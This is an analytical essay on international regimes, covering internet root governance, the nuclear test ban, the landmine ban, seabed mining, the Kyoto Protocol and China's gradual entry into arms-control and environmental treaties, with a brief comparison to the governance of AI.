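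States disagreed about whether the treaty still mattered. European states surveyed telephone and data companies and found none that used it, while the post-Soviet states found that their companies referred to it in contracts. The Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) argued that a new conference could revive the split of 2012. The society has a stake in the present system, since its subsidiary runs .org.

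The Doha conference ended on 27 November with 158 states signing its final documents. The ITU's closing announcement left out how the states had settled the internet proposals, and only authorised users can read the provisional texts, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. The conference also re-elected the ITU's American secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, with 164 of 173 votes. She ran unopposed, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*, whereas in 2022 she defeated a Russian candidate. The United States resists a larger ITU role on the internet but sponsors its secretary-general.

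### American power and technical competence

The handover can be read as a shrewd move by a hegemon that gave up formal control to entrench the rules it preferred. By 2014 NTIA's approval role was of little use to Washington and gave its critics their best argument. By ending the role on its own terms, the United States removed the grievance and kept control of the root from passing to the ITU. Multistakeholder language has also spread. CircleID counts 51 references to stakeholders or the multistakeholder approach in the 2025 UN text, compared with 22 in the Tunis agreement, though it adds that many governments support the idea only in words.

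But the American record looks less planned than this reading implies, and entrenchment describes the result better than the motive. The government promised in 1998 to give up its role, decided in 2005 to keep it, changed its mind again after the Snowden disclosures, and then had to overcome opposition in Congress.

A second reading credits the technical bodies. Engineers ran the root before ICANN existed, and the system has worked without government approval since 2016. This explains the system's reliability well, but not why ICANN runs the root instead of the ITU. The ITU has assigned telephone country codes for decades without trouble, so it could probably have learned to manage a list of domains. In 1997 the engineers were willing to involve the ITU, until the United States objected. American power determined who would run the system, and they ran it well enough that few networks had a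 reason to leave.

Even critics of the system, such as Russia and China, still keep their domains in the common root, although Russia passed a law in 2019 that provides for a national domain name system and China filters what its citizens can see online.

People disagree about whether this precedent applies to AI. *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026), from DENIC, the registry that runs Germany's .de, describes two camps. One, mostly from the internet community, wants to apply the principles of internet governance to AI. The other replies that data and algorithms, the critical resources of AI, are nothing like domain names and cannot be coordinated globally in the same way. The second camp is more convincing on safety limits. Networks have a reason to use the common root because leaving it would cut them off from everyone else, but a company may gain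 an advantage over its competitors by ignoring a limit on dangerous AI models. The precedent fits technical standards better, such as formats that let AI systems from different companies work together, because there too each user benefits when others use the same standard.

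## Regimes that major powers refused to join

A state that stays outside a treaty may lose very little, unlike a network that leaves the common internet root. Major powers have refused several treaties that most other governments wanted, with three kinds of result. The regime can fail outright, as the plan for biological weapons inspections did in 2001 after the United States rejected it. The other states can go ahead without the power that refused, which creates a norm (a shared standard of conduct) that binds only the states that accept it. Or they can rewrite the rules to suit the power that refused.

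Much depends on a technical clause that sets the condition for entry into force, the moment a treaty becomes binding.

| Treaty | Ratifications needed | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Law of the Sea Convention (1982) | Any 60 states | 1994 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | 44 named states | No |
| Mine Ban Convention (1997) | Any 40 states | 1999 |
| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | 55 states, including industrialised states with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | 2005 |
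| Nuclear ban treaty (2017) | Any 50 states | 2021 |

If a treaty enters into force once any forty states ratify it, no single government can block it, but all forty may be countries with little to give up. Requiring ratification by named states avoids that problem but gives each of them a veto.

### The nuclear test ban

The Partial Test Ban of 1963 left states free to test underground. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) closes that gap by committing its members not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", in the text reprinted in NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026). Negotiations began in January 1994 in the Conference on Disarmament, the successor to the superpowers' Geneva committee. Disagreement over a mandate had blocked progress there for years, according to *History of the Treaty* by UNODA, the UN's disarmament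 office. India then used the conference's consensus rule to block the finished text. Australia took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3.

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty takes effect 180 days after the last of the 44 states whose ratification it requires has ratified (Peace and Health Blog, *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty*, 2026). Those states had all taken part in the Geneva conference and had nuclear power or research reactors. Britain, Russia and China had insisted on a rule that would bind India, Pakistan and Israel as well as the five recognised nuclear powers. Such a rule makes sense for a restraint regime, which one capable outsider can defeat. But it also meant that India, which regarded the rule as an attempt to coerce it, could keep the treaty from binding anybody.

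President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature. In October 1999 the Senate voted 51 to 48 against the treaty, which needed 67 votes in favour. Republican senators argued that a ban would make it harder to modernise the American arsenal and that other countries would cheat undetected, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. President Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively", but focused on a treaty with Russia to limit long-range weapons. No president has asked the Senate to vote again.

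Nine of the 44 states that must ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty before it can take effect have not done so or have withdrawn their ratification. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023, a move President Putin presented as matching the American position. Russian officials still blame the United States for the treaty's failure to take effect, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reports in *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026).

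The treaty has therefore failed legally, but in practice states have almost stopped testing. They have conducted more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since 1945 but fewer than twelve in the past three decades, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea, the only country to have tested openly this century, last did so in September 2017. The treaty has 179 ratifications, the latest from Tonga. Its organisation, still formally provisional, runs a worldwide network of instruments that detect explosions. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) describes the network as more effective than the negotiators expected.

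It is hard to tell how much of the halt in nuclear testing is due to the treaty. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992, before negotiations had begun. The United States carried out more than half of all tests, so it has the most data and the least to learn from new ones. The experts interviewed in *Experts* (Losey 2025) agreed that if it resumed full tests, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up. Self-interest alone may therefore explain American restraint. It is a weaker explanation for why France and China hurried to complete a series of tests and then stopped for good in 1996, just before the treaty opened for signature. India and Pakistan have not signed the treaty, but neither has tested since 1998. They may have learned what they needed, but both also faced sanctions and wide condemnation for breaking a ban that was not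 in force.

In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered the United States to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary soon denied any plan for nuclear explosions, and eleven months later the United States had not carried one out. In 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a very small nuclear test in June 2020 at Lop Nur, China's old test site. China denies it, and the seismic data are inconclusive. If the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty were in force, members could send inspectors to a suspicious site at short notice, which might settle the matter. The senators who rejected the treaty in 1999 were right that instruments alone could miss a very small test, but their vote also helped keep inspectors out.

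The American government has since looked for partial substitutes. In September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons, set off a large chemical explosion underground in Nevada to improve its ability to recognise small nuclear ones (NNSA 2026). A week later, Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported that the Trump administration was pressing China to agree to reciprocal visits to nuclear sites. Such visits would depend on the goodwill of the two governments, and the halt in testing also depends on goodwill. At the CTBT Article XIV Conference (2025), the treaty's supporters acknowledged that voluntary moratoria lack the permanent and binding effect that only entry into force would bring.

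### The mine ban

Antipersonnel mines explode when somebody steps on or touches them, even decades after a war has ended. Governments tried to limit them through an existing weapons convention, but those talks worked by consensus and in May 1996 produced only partial restrictions. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised a conference in Ottawa by inviting every government to come back in December 1997 and sign a complete ban, without having cleared the idea with the major powers. Canada provided entrepreneurial leadership with almost no material power behind it. Its partners were Norway, Austria, South Africa and other middle powers, which have real diplomatic weight but cannot match the strongest states, and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of charities and activists.

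Russia and China stayed out of the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. The United States joined the final negotiations in Oslo that September and asked for several changes, including an exception for its mines in Korea and a nine-year delay for some obligations. The conference could decide by a two-thirds majority, so the United States had no veto, and the other delegations refused. As a result, the strongest military power did not join, but an exception for Korea would have encouraged every state with a dangerous border to ask for one too. In December, 122 countries signed, and the treaty entered into force on 1 March 1999.

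*Siem Reap Angkor* (Meeting of the States Parties to the Mine Ban Convention, 2025) collects statements from non-members explaining why they have not joined the treaty. India wants effective alternatives to mines first. Iran and Kazakhstan cite their long land borders, and South Korea cites the situation on the Korean peninsula. Armenia is ready to join if its neighbours do the same, while Azerbaijan stays out because of Armenia's military posture. Egypt objects that the treaty does not require the states that mined its territory in the Second World War to clear the mines, and that it was negotiated outside the United Nations.

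Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025), from the campaign's annual survey, reports that 94 members have destroyed more than 55 million mines. Greece and Ukraine missed their deadlines for destroying theirs by well over a decade. Members must also clear their land of mines, and 31 had finished by 2025, though most of the others have asked for more time. Clearance teams destroyed another 115,000 mines in 2025, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026). The Monitor still lists twelve states as producers, all outside the treaty, but only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be actively making or developing mines.

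Mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 10% more than the year before, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). The total was about half that in 2013, the lowest year on record. But two countries outside the mine ban treaty, Myanmar with 1,891 casualties and Syria with 1,602, accounted for half of the 2025 total, according to figures in Associated Press' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Armed groups that aren't bound by any treaty also make their own mines, which caused more casualties in 2024 than any other kind of device. The totals depend too heavily on a few wars to show what the ban has achieved.

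Some non-members have suspended exports of antipersonnel mines, including Israel (since 1994), South Korea (since 1995), Kazakhstan (since 1997) and India. The treaty cannot have caused the earlier suspensions, because nobody had proposed it yet. The campaign against mines predates the treaty and probably influenced both it and the suspensions. States that had no plans to sell mines also lost little by suspending exports.

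American conduct is the best test of the ban's influence, since the United States had the means to ignore it. The country stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992, and apart from one incident in Afghanistan it has not used them since the Gulf War of 1991. It is not on the Monitor's list of producers, and in 2024 it was among the three largest donors to mine clearance and aid for victims. For much of the treaty's life, the United States behaved roughly like a member with an exception for Korea. In November and December 2024, President Biden announced two transfers of antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, which broke with the export moratorium and his own 2022 policy. On 19 December 2025, the Trump administration lifted the prohibition on using the mines. According to *Understanding Landmines*, a guide by the Quaker lobby group FCNL, the United States still has about three million of them, and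 its new policy also allows production and transfers. The norm affected American policy while the United States had little need of mines, but successive presidents could set it aside without breaking any legal obligation.

Russia has used mines extensively in Ukraine since 2022, and five of its neighbours have responded by leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended withdrawal because the military threat to countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown. Finland followed, and by the spring of 2026 all five had left, the first states ever to do so. Ukraine, which cannot legally withdraw during a war, has tried to suspend the treaty's operation instead.

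The military case for leaving the treaty was not obvious. Landmine Monitor (2025) reports that the Latvian armed forces had advised against withdrawal in January 2024, when their commander thought other weapons far more efficient, and that the Estonian forces had also seen no need to leave. The ministers may have wanted mainly to reassure their voters and show Russia that they were serious. The ban held much better in countries far from a neighbour that had refused to join. All 27 EU members belonged to the treaty in 2025, and 22 do now. Worldwide, the treaty has 162 members after Lebanon, Tonga and the Marshall Islands recently joined.

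Landmines suited a treaty without the major powers partly because most of the benefit does not depend on every capable state joining. A country that clears its fields and destroys its stocks protects its own farmers and children even if Russia and China do nothing.

Campaigners tried the same method on nuclear weapons, with less success. In July 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the negotiations, as did almost every country that relies on American nuclear protection. The treaty entered into force in January 2021, but it has not removed any warheads because its members had none. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) finds that after about three and a half years the treaty fell behind the pace at which states had joined the nonproliferation treaty, the test ban, and the biological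 and chemical weapons conventions. Its supporters hope to stigmatise nuclear weapons over time, as the mine campaign did with mines. So far the nuclear-armed states have shown no sign of giving way, and several are enlarging their arsenals.

### Mining the deep seabed

The delegates in Oslo refused to change the landmine ban for the United States, but the parties to the Law of the Sea Convention did change their rules on seabed mining to accommodate it.

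Nodules rich in nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese lie on parts of the ocean floor that belong to no country. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed that this area be the "common heritage of mankind", an idea the General Assembly endorsed in 1970. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea put an International Seabed Authority in charge. The Authority would license mining companies, share the proceeds, limit production to protect countries that mined the same metals on land, and run its own mining enterprise. Private companies would have to sell their technology to that enterprise.

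President Reagan refused to sign the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. He supported most of it, including the rules on navigation, but objected to the forced sale of mining technology, the production limits, and a voting system that guaranteed the United States no influence. A future conference could also amend the mining rules without American consent. West Germany and Britain stayed out too. The convention needed only 60 ratifications, so these countries could not prevent it from taking effect. But by the early 1990s almost all the states that had ratified were developing countries, and the International Seabed Authority was about to open without the states that had the money to fund it and the companies to do the mining.

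The UN secretary-general began informal talks on the problem in 1990, and the General Assembly adopted a new agreement in July 1994, less than four months before the convention took effect. The agreement dropped the compulsory sale of technology and the production limits, and required the Authority's own enterprise to operate on commercial terms. It guaranteed the United States a seat on the Authority's governing council if it joined, and set voting rules that let a small group of industrialised states block decisions. The agreement overrides the original mining rules wherever the two conflict.

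Morton (2017), in *Political Leadership and Global Governance*, regards the ocean negotiations as a success for ideas and skilled diplomacy over material power, and the deadlock over mining as one of the best examples of the limits of material power. That is fair for 1982, when the United States could not get the terms it wanted, but it fits 1994 poorly. The revised terms met nearly all of Reagan's objections, and the other states agreed to them largely because they needed the rich countries to join.

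The concessions on seabed mining were meant mainly to bring the United States into the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, but it still has not joined. They did persuade other industrial countries, and Germany, Italy, France, Japan and Britain had all joined by 1997. The Clinton administration signed the 1994 agreement containing the concessions and sent it to the Senate with the convention. Opponents there saw the International Seabed Authority as a threat to American sovereignty, and the full Senate has never voted on either treaty. The other states had changed the rules before the United States ratified, and Clinton could not promise ratification because it required the Senate's consent.

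The United States nevertheless kept roughly to the regime for three decades. When the American company Lockheed Martin became interested in the nodules again, it obtained exploration contracts from the Authority through a British subsidiary, presumably because an internationally recognised claim was safer than an American one. Then, in April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up mining licences under a 1980 law that Congress had passed as a stopgap until a treaty was ready. Within days The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that already held exploration rights from the Authority, applied through its American subsidiary to mine in the Pacific. The Authority had by then issued about thirty exploration contracts but had not finished its rules for commercial mining, which gave companies that wanted to start mining soon a reason to apply elsewhere.

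China, France and other members of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea objected that no state may unilaterally license mining of the international seabed. The convention forbids them to recognise claims made outside its system, and if they also refused to process or buy the metals, an American licence would be worth less. But unlike the ozone treaty, the convention has no detailed trade ban, and the nickel in a battery would be difficult to trace to a particular patch of seabed.

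### The Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 set limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries for the years 2008 to 2012. The United States was supposed to cut its emissions to 7% below their 1990 level, the European Union to 8% below and Japan to 6% below, while Russia had only to stay at its 1990 level. Developing countries, including China and India, had no limits.

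Five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. Clinton's government signed the protocol anyway but never submitted it to the Senate for ratification, and President George W. Bush rejected it in March 2001. Sunstein attributes American leadership on ozone to its enormous expected benefits, and he also explains the rejection of Kyoto by comparing costs and benefits. He cites estimates by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer that the protocol would cost the United States $325 billion and bring it $12 billion in benefits. Later estimates of the damage from climate change were higher, but few American politicians in 2001 thought the treaty was worth the cost.

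The protocol could still enter into force without the United States, but the American refusal changed which countries could block it. Ratification was needed from industrialised countries that together accounted for at least 55% of the group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for 36.1%, the countries of the European Union together for 24.2%, Russia for 17.4% and Japan for 8.5%.

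| Who stays out | Largest share the rest can reach | Enough for 55%? |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 82.6% | Yes |
| United States | 63.9% | Yes |
| United States and Japan | 55.4% | Just |
| United States, Japan and Australia | 53.3% | No |
| United States and Russia | 46.5% | No |

If the United States had joined, the protocol could have taken effect without Russia. Without the United States, the remaining countries exceeded the required share of emissions by only 8.9 percentage points. Russia was the only country with a larger share than that, so it was the only single country that could block the protocol. The European Union's members could also have blocked it by acting together, but the EU was its strongest supporter.

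Other governments also saw that they had bargaining power. Japan could not quite block the protocol alone, but it could with Canada or with Australia, which, like the United States, refused to ratify. At talks in Bonn and Marrakesh in 2001, the Europeans accepted generous rules that let Japan, Canada and Russia count carbon absorbed by their forests towards their targets. Russia's allowance for forest management nearly doubled between the two meetings.

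By early 2004, the countries that had ratified the Kyoto Protocol accounted for about 44% of industrialised countries' 1990 emissions. The protocol needed another 11 points to take effect, which only Russia or the United States could supply. Russia's emissions had fallen by about a third with the collapse of the Soviet economy, so it could meet its target without effort and sell its unused allowances. But the American refusal had removed the largest likely buyer, and Putin's economic adviser, Andrei Illarionov, campaigned against the treaty as a threat to growth.

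Russia also wanted to join the World Trade Organization, for which it needed the European Union's agreement. The two sides agreed on terms in May 2004, with the EU accepting a much slower rise in Russian domestic gas prices than it had demanded. Putin said the same day that the EU's flexibility would help and that Russia would speed up its move towards ratifying the Kyoto Protocol. Russia ratified the protocol in November, and it entered into force on 16 February 2005. Russia might well have ratified anyway, since it had allowances to sell and no cuts to make, but its veto let it wait until the EU had made concessions.

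All 36 countries that took part fully in the Kyoto Protocol's first commitment period complied with it, according to their final accounts. Only nine emitted more than their targets allowed, and they covered the difference with credits from elsewhere. Together, the 36 countries' emissions were below their targets by an average of 2.4 billion tonnes a year. But *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period* (Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen, 2016), which examined those accounts, attributes about 2.2 billion tonnes of that margin to "hot air", meaning targets so loose that countries such as Russia and Ukraine would have met them without any climate policy.

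A country with a loose target could comply with the protocol without cutting emissions, so compliance does not show that the protocol reduced them. *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2012) estimated that a binding target lowered a country's domestic emissions by about 7%. Its carbon footprint, which also counts the emissions from making the goods it imports, did not fall, because it imported more goods. The ozone treaty had a trade clause meant to prevent this kind of leakage, but Kyoto did not. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies* (Almer and Winkler, 2017) compared major emitters that had targets with weighted combinations of countries that had none, and found very little evidence that targets reduced even domestic emissions. The studies disagree about domestic emissions, but neither suggests a large effect on the atmosphere.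 World carbon dioxide emissions rose by about half between 1990 and 2012, mostly in countries without targets.

Kyoto therefore came closer to outright failure than the mine ban did, although it entered into force and its members obeyed it. Its effect depended on total emissions, and the largest emitters of the time had either refused limits or never been asked to accept any. The remaining members also became less willing to accept limits. Canada, which was far above its target, withdrew before it had to buy credits to cover the gap. Japan and Russia declined new targets for 2013 to 2020, and the amendment setting these targets entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

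## How China came to join arms control and environmental regimes

The Kyoto Protocol set no limit on China's emissions, and China refused to sign the Partial Test Ban Treaty. In July 1963 the Chinese government called the test ban a fraud by which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain hoped to keep their nuclear monopoly, and demanded complete nuclear disarmament instead. It attacked the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in similar terms. Chinese diplomats helped draft neither treaty, and the government in Taiwan held China's seat at the United Nations until 1971. China began to join arms control and environmental regimes in the 1980s. The dates below come mostly from Carnegie Endowment (2001) and the treaty list of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

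| Year | Regime | China's step |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Biological Weapons Convention | Joined |
| 1991 | Montreal Protocol | Joined |
| 1992 | NPT | Joined as a nuclear-weapon state |
| 1996 | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Signed, but has not ratified |
| 1997 | Chemical Weapons Convention | Ratified |
| 2004 | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Joined |
| 2016 | Paris Agreement | Ratified |
| 2021 | Kigali Amendment | Ratified |

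China has still not joined the mine ban and has never accepted a limit on the size of its nuclear arsenal. It also does not belong to the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that restrict exports of missiles able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. China applied to join in 2004, according to the government white paper *China's National Defense in 2004* (China Daily, 2004), but the members have not admitted it.

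Political scientists disagree about why China changed course. Johnston (2007), in *Social States*, argues that international bodies socialise the officials who work in them, and that Chinese diplomats copied other delegations' routines, came to care about praise and criticism, and sometimes changed their minds. Medeiros (2002), in *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*, gives more weight to American rewards and threats. Others think China joined when the benefits of membership, including any side payment, outweighed the drawbacks. These explanations overlap, since a good reputation and avoiding sanctions are both benefits. One way to tell them apart is to look at what changed shortly before China agreed.

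### The price of joining the ozone treaty

Chinese ministries were divided over the Montreal Protocol, according to officials interviewed for *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Zhao and Ortolano, 2003). The Ministry of Chemical Industry worried about its newly opened CFC factories, and the State Planning Commission thought China could not afford substitutes. But the Ministry of Light Industry, which supervised refrigerator makers, wanted to join because the treaty's trade clause would otherwise shut their products out of member countries. The ministries eventually agreed that China would stay out until the treaty guaranteed developing countries money and technology.

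China could delay joining the Montreal Protocol because it made and used more ozone-depleting chemicals than any other developing country, and its consumption was growing quickly. At the members' first meeting, in Helsinki in 1989, its delegates proposed an international fund, and India pressed for one too. In London a year later, the members created the Multilateral Fund with $160 million for its first three years, and promised another $80 million if China and India joined. American legislation of the same year (*42 USC 7671p*) also tied extra money to the two countries' membership. At the members' June 1991 meeting, China announced that it would join and the members raised the Fund to $200 million, as a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1991). India joined in 1992.

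A cost-benefit account fits this case best. The trade clause had been in the treaty since 1987, but China did not join until the Fund existed. It was just as careful about costs after joining, and for years declined to ratify amendments covering the pesticide methyl bromide because the agriculture ministry and the state tobacco monopoly objected. China also cared about its image, and spent about $2.2 million to host the members' meeting in 1999, but Zhao and Ortolano regard the Fund as the dominant incentive. Chinese companies have received more than $1 billion from the Fund, over a third of the total, according to Dialogue Earth.

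### Six nuclear tests, then a signature

China gave up nuclear tests without compensation from any fund. When negotiations on the comprehensive test ban began in January 1994, the other four recognised nuclear powers had suspended testing. China had conducted about forty tests, compared with more than a thousand by the United States. Chinese weapons scientists wanted to keep testing, partly because they feared that American missile defences might one day make China's small arsenal useless.

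China therefore tested and negotiated at the same time. *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* (Gill and Medeiros, 2000) reports that China conducted six tests between June 1994 and July 1996, about twice its usual rate. Its delegates in Geneva asked for an exception for "peaceful" nuclear explosions and contested the rules on inspection, which probably also gained time. In June 1996 China announced that it would test once more and then stop, and it soon dropped its main objections. It carried out the last test on 29 July and signed the treaty on 24 September.

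China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 even though it left China behind in nuclear weapons development. After France's last test in January of that year, China was the only country still testing. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, which lie near the Chinese test site, lodged formal protests. The Foreign Ministry argued that China's standing as a responsible great power was at stake, and the leadership sided with it against the military. This was the first multilateral treaty in which China accepted verified limits on its own weapons. It had previously joined the treaties on outer space and the seabed, but those did not restrict its forces in practice.

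Johnston attributes the signature to this kind of social pressure. He looked for side payments or sanctions that could explain it instead, but found them insufficient. *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought*, Olson's (2012) review of the book, notes that the evidence comes largely from anonymous interviews with Chinese, American and Canadian officials between 1996 and 2001, and that it is hard to show that socialisation caused the change in policy. *Coercive Engagement* gives a less flattering account, in which the United States and its allies held China to its own words. A government that had demanded total nuclear disarmament since 1963 could hardly reject a ban on testing. Gill and Medeiros describe the Foreign Ministry as arguing from China's national interests, which suggests that Chinese leaders signed more to avoid embarrassment than because they had come to believe in the ban.

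China also faced some material pressure. Japan suspended its grant aid after a Chinese test in May 1995, though it never cut off its loans, which were most of its aid. Once China had signed the test ban treaty, Japan began talks on about $5.3 billion in new loans. China may also have needed further tests less than outsiders assumed, since the government said in 1999 that it had mastered neutron bombs and smaller warheads in the 1970s and 1980s. But the Chinese military did not think it had finished testing. China seems to have signed out of concern for its image, though the needs of its weapons programme influenced the timing.

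Concern for its image did not lead China to sign the mine ban a year later, which the United States and Russia also refused to sign. Criticism probably has the most effect when a government faces it alone.

### American pressure on exports

In the early 1980s Chinese companies sold nuclear equipment abroad without international inspections, and China directly helped Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. Later in the decade its companies also sold missiles, mainly in the Middle East and South Asia. Medeiros studied two decades of American efforts to stop this trade. By 2002 the United States had imposed sanctions on China six times for exports related to weapons of mass destruction, and no other country had done so.

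The main incentive was access to American technology. The two governments signed an agreement on civilian nuclear trade in 1985, but it could not take effect until the president certified that China was not spreading nuclear weapons. In 1987 the Reagan administration stopped loosening its controls on high technology for China because China had sold anti-ship missiles to Iran. China privately promised to stop the sales, and the administration lifted the freeze in 1988. The pattern continued in the 1990s:

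- **1992:** China promised to follow the original guidelines of the missile group in return for an end to American sanctions.
- **1995:** After American pressure, China suspended a plan to sell Iran two power reactors.
- **1996:** Under threat of sanctions over a sale of magnets to a Pakistani nuclear plant, China promised not to assist any nuclear facility that was not under international inspection.
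- **1997:** China published its first detailed rules on nuclear exports. At a summit that October, it promised in writing to begin no new nuclear cooperation with Iran, and it cancelled a uranium conversion plant there. President Clinton then moved to put the 1985 agreement into effect.

The promise on Iran is the best evidence for Medeiros's argument, because the NPT allowed nuclear trade with Iran and no other government was pressing China nearly as hard to end it as the United States was. Chinese officials told Gill and Medeiros that their leaders had acted mainly to improve relations with Washington. China's nuclear industry had not lobbied much for the deal, since it could already buy reactor technology from Russia, France and Canada.

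American pressure achieved less on missiles. China interpreted its promises narrowly. It helped Iran build a missile with a range of 180 kilometres, below the missile group's threshold, although some of the same equipment could be used for longer-range missiles. It also declined to accept the group's list of controlled parts. Medeiros attributes the contrast to conditions inside China. Chinese officials had gradually accepted that the spread of nuclear weapons was bad for China, and the nuclear industry was small enough to supervise. But few officials thought missiles were a special kind of weapon, the aerospace companies needed the income, and many officers asked why China should restrain its sales while the United States armed Taiwan.

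The NPT is an exception to Medeiros's argument, as he acknowledges. China joined in 1992 without any particular American inducement. China could keep its weapons under the treaty, almost every other country already belonged, and France was about to join. After the violent suppression of the Tiananmen protests in 1989, Chinese leaders also wanted to repair the country's reputation. Membership brought prestige with little sacrifice, so image and cost-benefit accounts both explain the decision to join well. The Nuclear Suppliers Group admitted China in May 2004, according to Lucas's *China Enters the Nuclear Suppliers Group*.

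China has continued to link nonproliferation to Taiwan. *A Plum for a Peach* (2026) finds that when Chinese leaders felt secure about Taiwan, they supported UN sanctions over North Korea's nuclear programme and even suspended oil exports to the country. When they thought the United States was challenging them over Taiwan, they tended to protect North Korea. American pressure can therefore win concessions from China, but China may withdraw them when relations worsen.

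### Illegal CFC-11

China's compliance with the ozone treaty is easier to check than a private promise about missile parts, because scientists can measure the chemicals in the air. China started poorly. In 1996 its production of ozone-depleting chemicals was 94% above its own voluntary target, and its consumption was 65% above. The environment agency in Beijing had kept local environmental bureaus out of the work, so many factories went unchecked. Ministries had a reason to overstate consumption, because they could then claim more money. More than a thousand small foam manufacturers received nothing from the Multilateral Fund, and many had never heard of it or of the limits on CFCs.

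The agency gave local bureaus a role from 1997. The Multilateral Fund had financed one factory at a time, which did not stop other factories from using more ozone-depleting chemicals. It began to finance whole industries instead and released each year's money only if China met a national target. *The Multilateral Fund and China's Compliance with the Montreal Protocol* judges this method far more effective. China met its first binding limit, a freeze on CFCs, in 1999. The treaty required developing countries to end CFC production by 2010.

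In 2018 Stephen Montzka, a scientist at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and colleagues reported that annual emissions of CFC-11, once widely used to make insulating foam, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes since 2012. Old foam and refrigerators still leak the gas, but these leaks should have been declining, so somebody was evidently making it again. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam companies that admitted to using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

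A second team, led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol, used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to locate the source. Gas concentrations there rose when the wind blew from certain regions, so the team could trace the emissions to those regions. In 2019 it reported that eastern China was emitting about 7,000 tonnes a year more than before 2013, mostly from Shandong and Hebei provinces. This was about 40% to 60% of the worldwide increase. Nobody has firmly located the rest, because much of the world has no monitoring station close enough.

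Chinese authorities inspected factories, closed illegal workshops and tightened monitoring, but said they found far too little CFC-11 to explain the measurements. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen back to about their earlier level, and world emissions had dropped by about 18,000 tonnes in a single year. The treaty's members did not penalise China.

There is no good evidence that the Chinese government approved of the production, and a government that wanted to cheat would probably not have ended it so fast. But the government failed to notice or stop a violation of thousands of tonnes a year until foreigners published the evidence. The small foam makers the Fund had missed in the 1990s were an early sign of this weakness. The episode also shows how much China's compliance depended on measurements it did not control.

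### Joint sponsorship on climate

China joined most of these regimes after other states had written the main rules, whereas it proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization itself in 2025. On climate, China and the United States together helped set the terms. They settled disputed points between themselves and announced the results before other governments had agreed, though they did not present a common draft treaty as the United States and the Soviet Union had done with the NPT.

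China, India and Brazil had resisted proposals to use the Montreal Protocol to control HFCs, the greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs. They argued that HFCs belonged in the UN climate talks, where developing countries had no binding limits. In June 2013 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping met in California and agreed to use the Montreal Protocol to reduce HFCs. China had a financial reason to prefer that treaty, because two months earlier the treaty's Multilateral Fund had agreed to pay it up to $385 million to end its production of HCFCs, another group of CFC substitutes.

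India held out after the United States and China reached their agreement on HFCs, and formal negotiations did not start until late 2015. The Kigali Amendment of October 2016 gave India and several other hot countries until 2028 to freeze their use of HFCs, while China and most developing countries had to freeze theirs in 2024. China ratified the amendment in June 2021, over a year before the United States.

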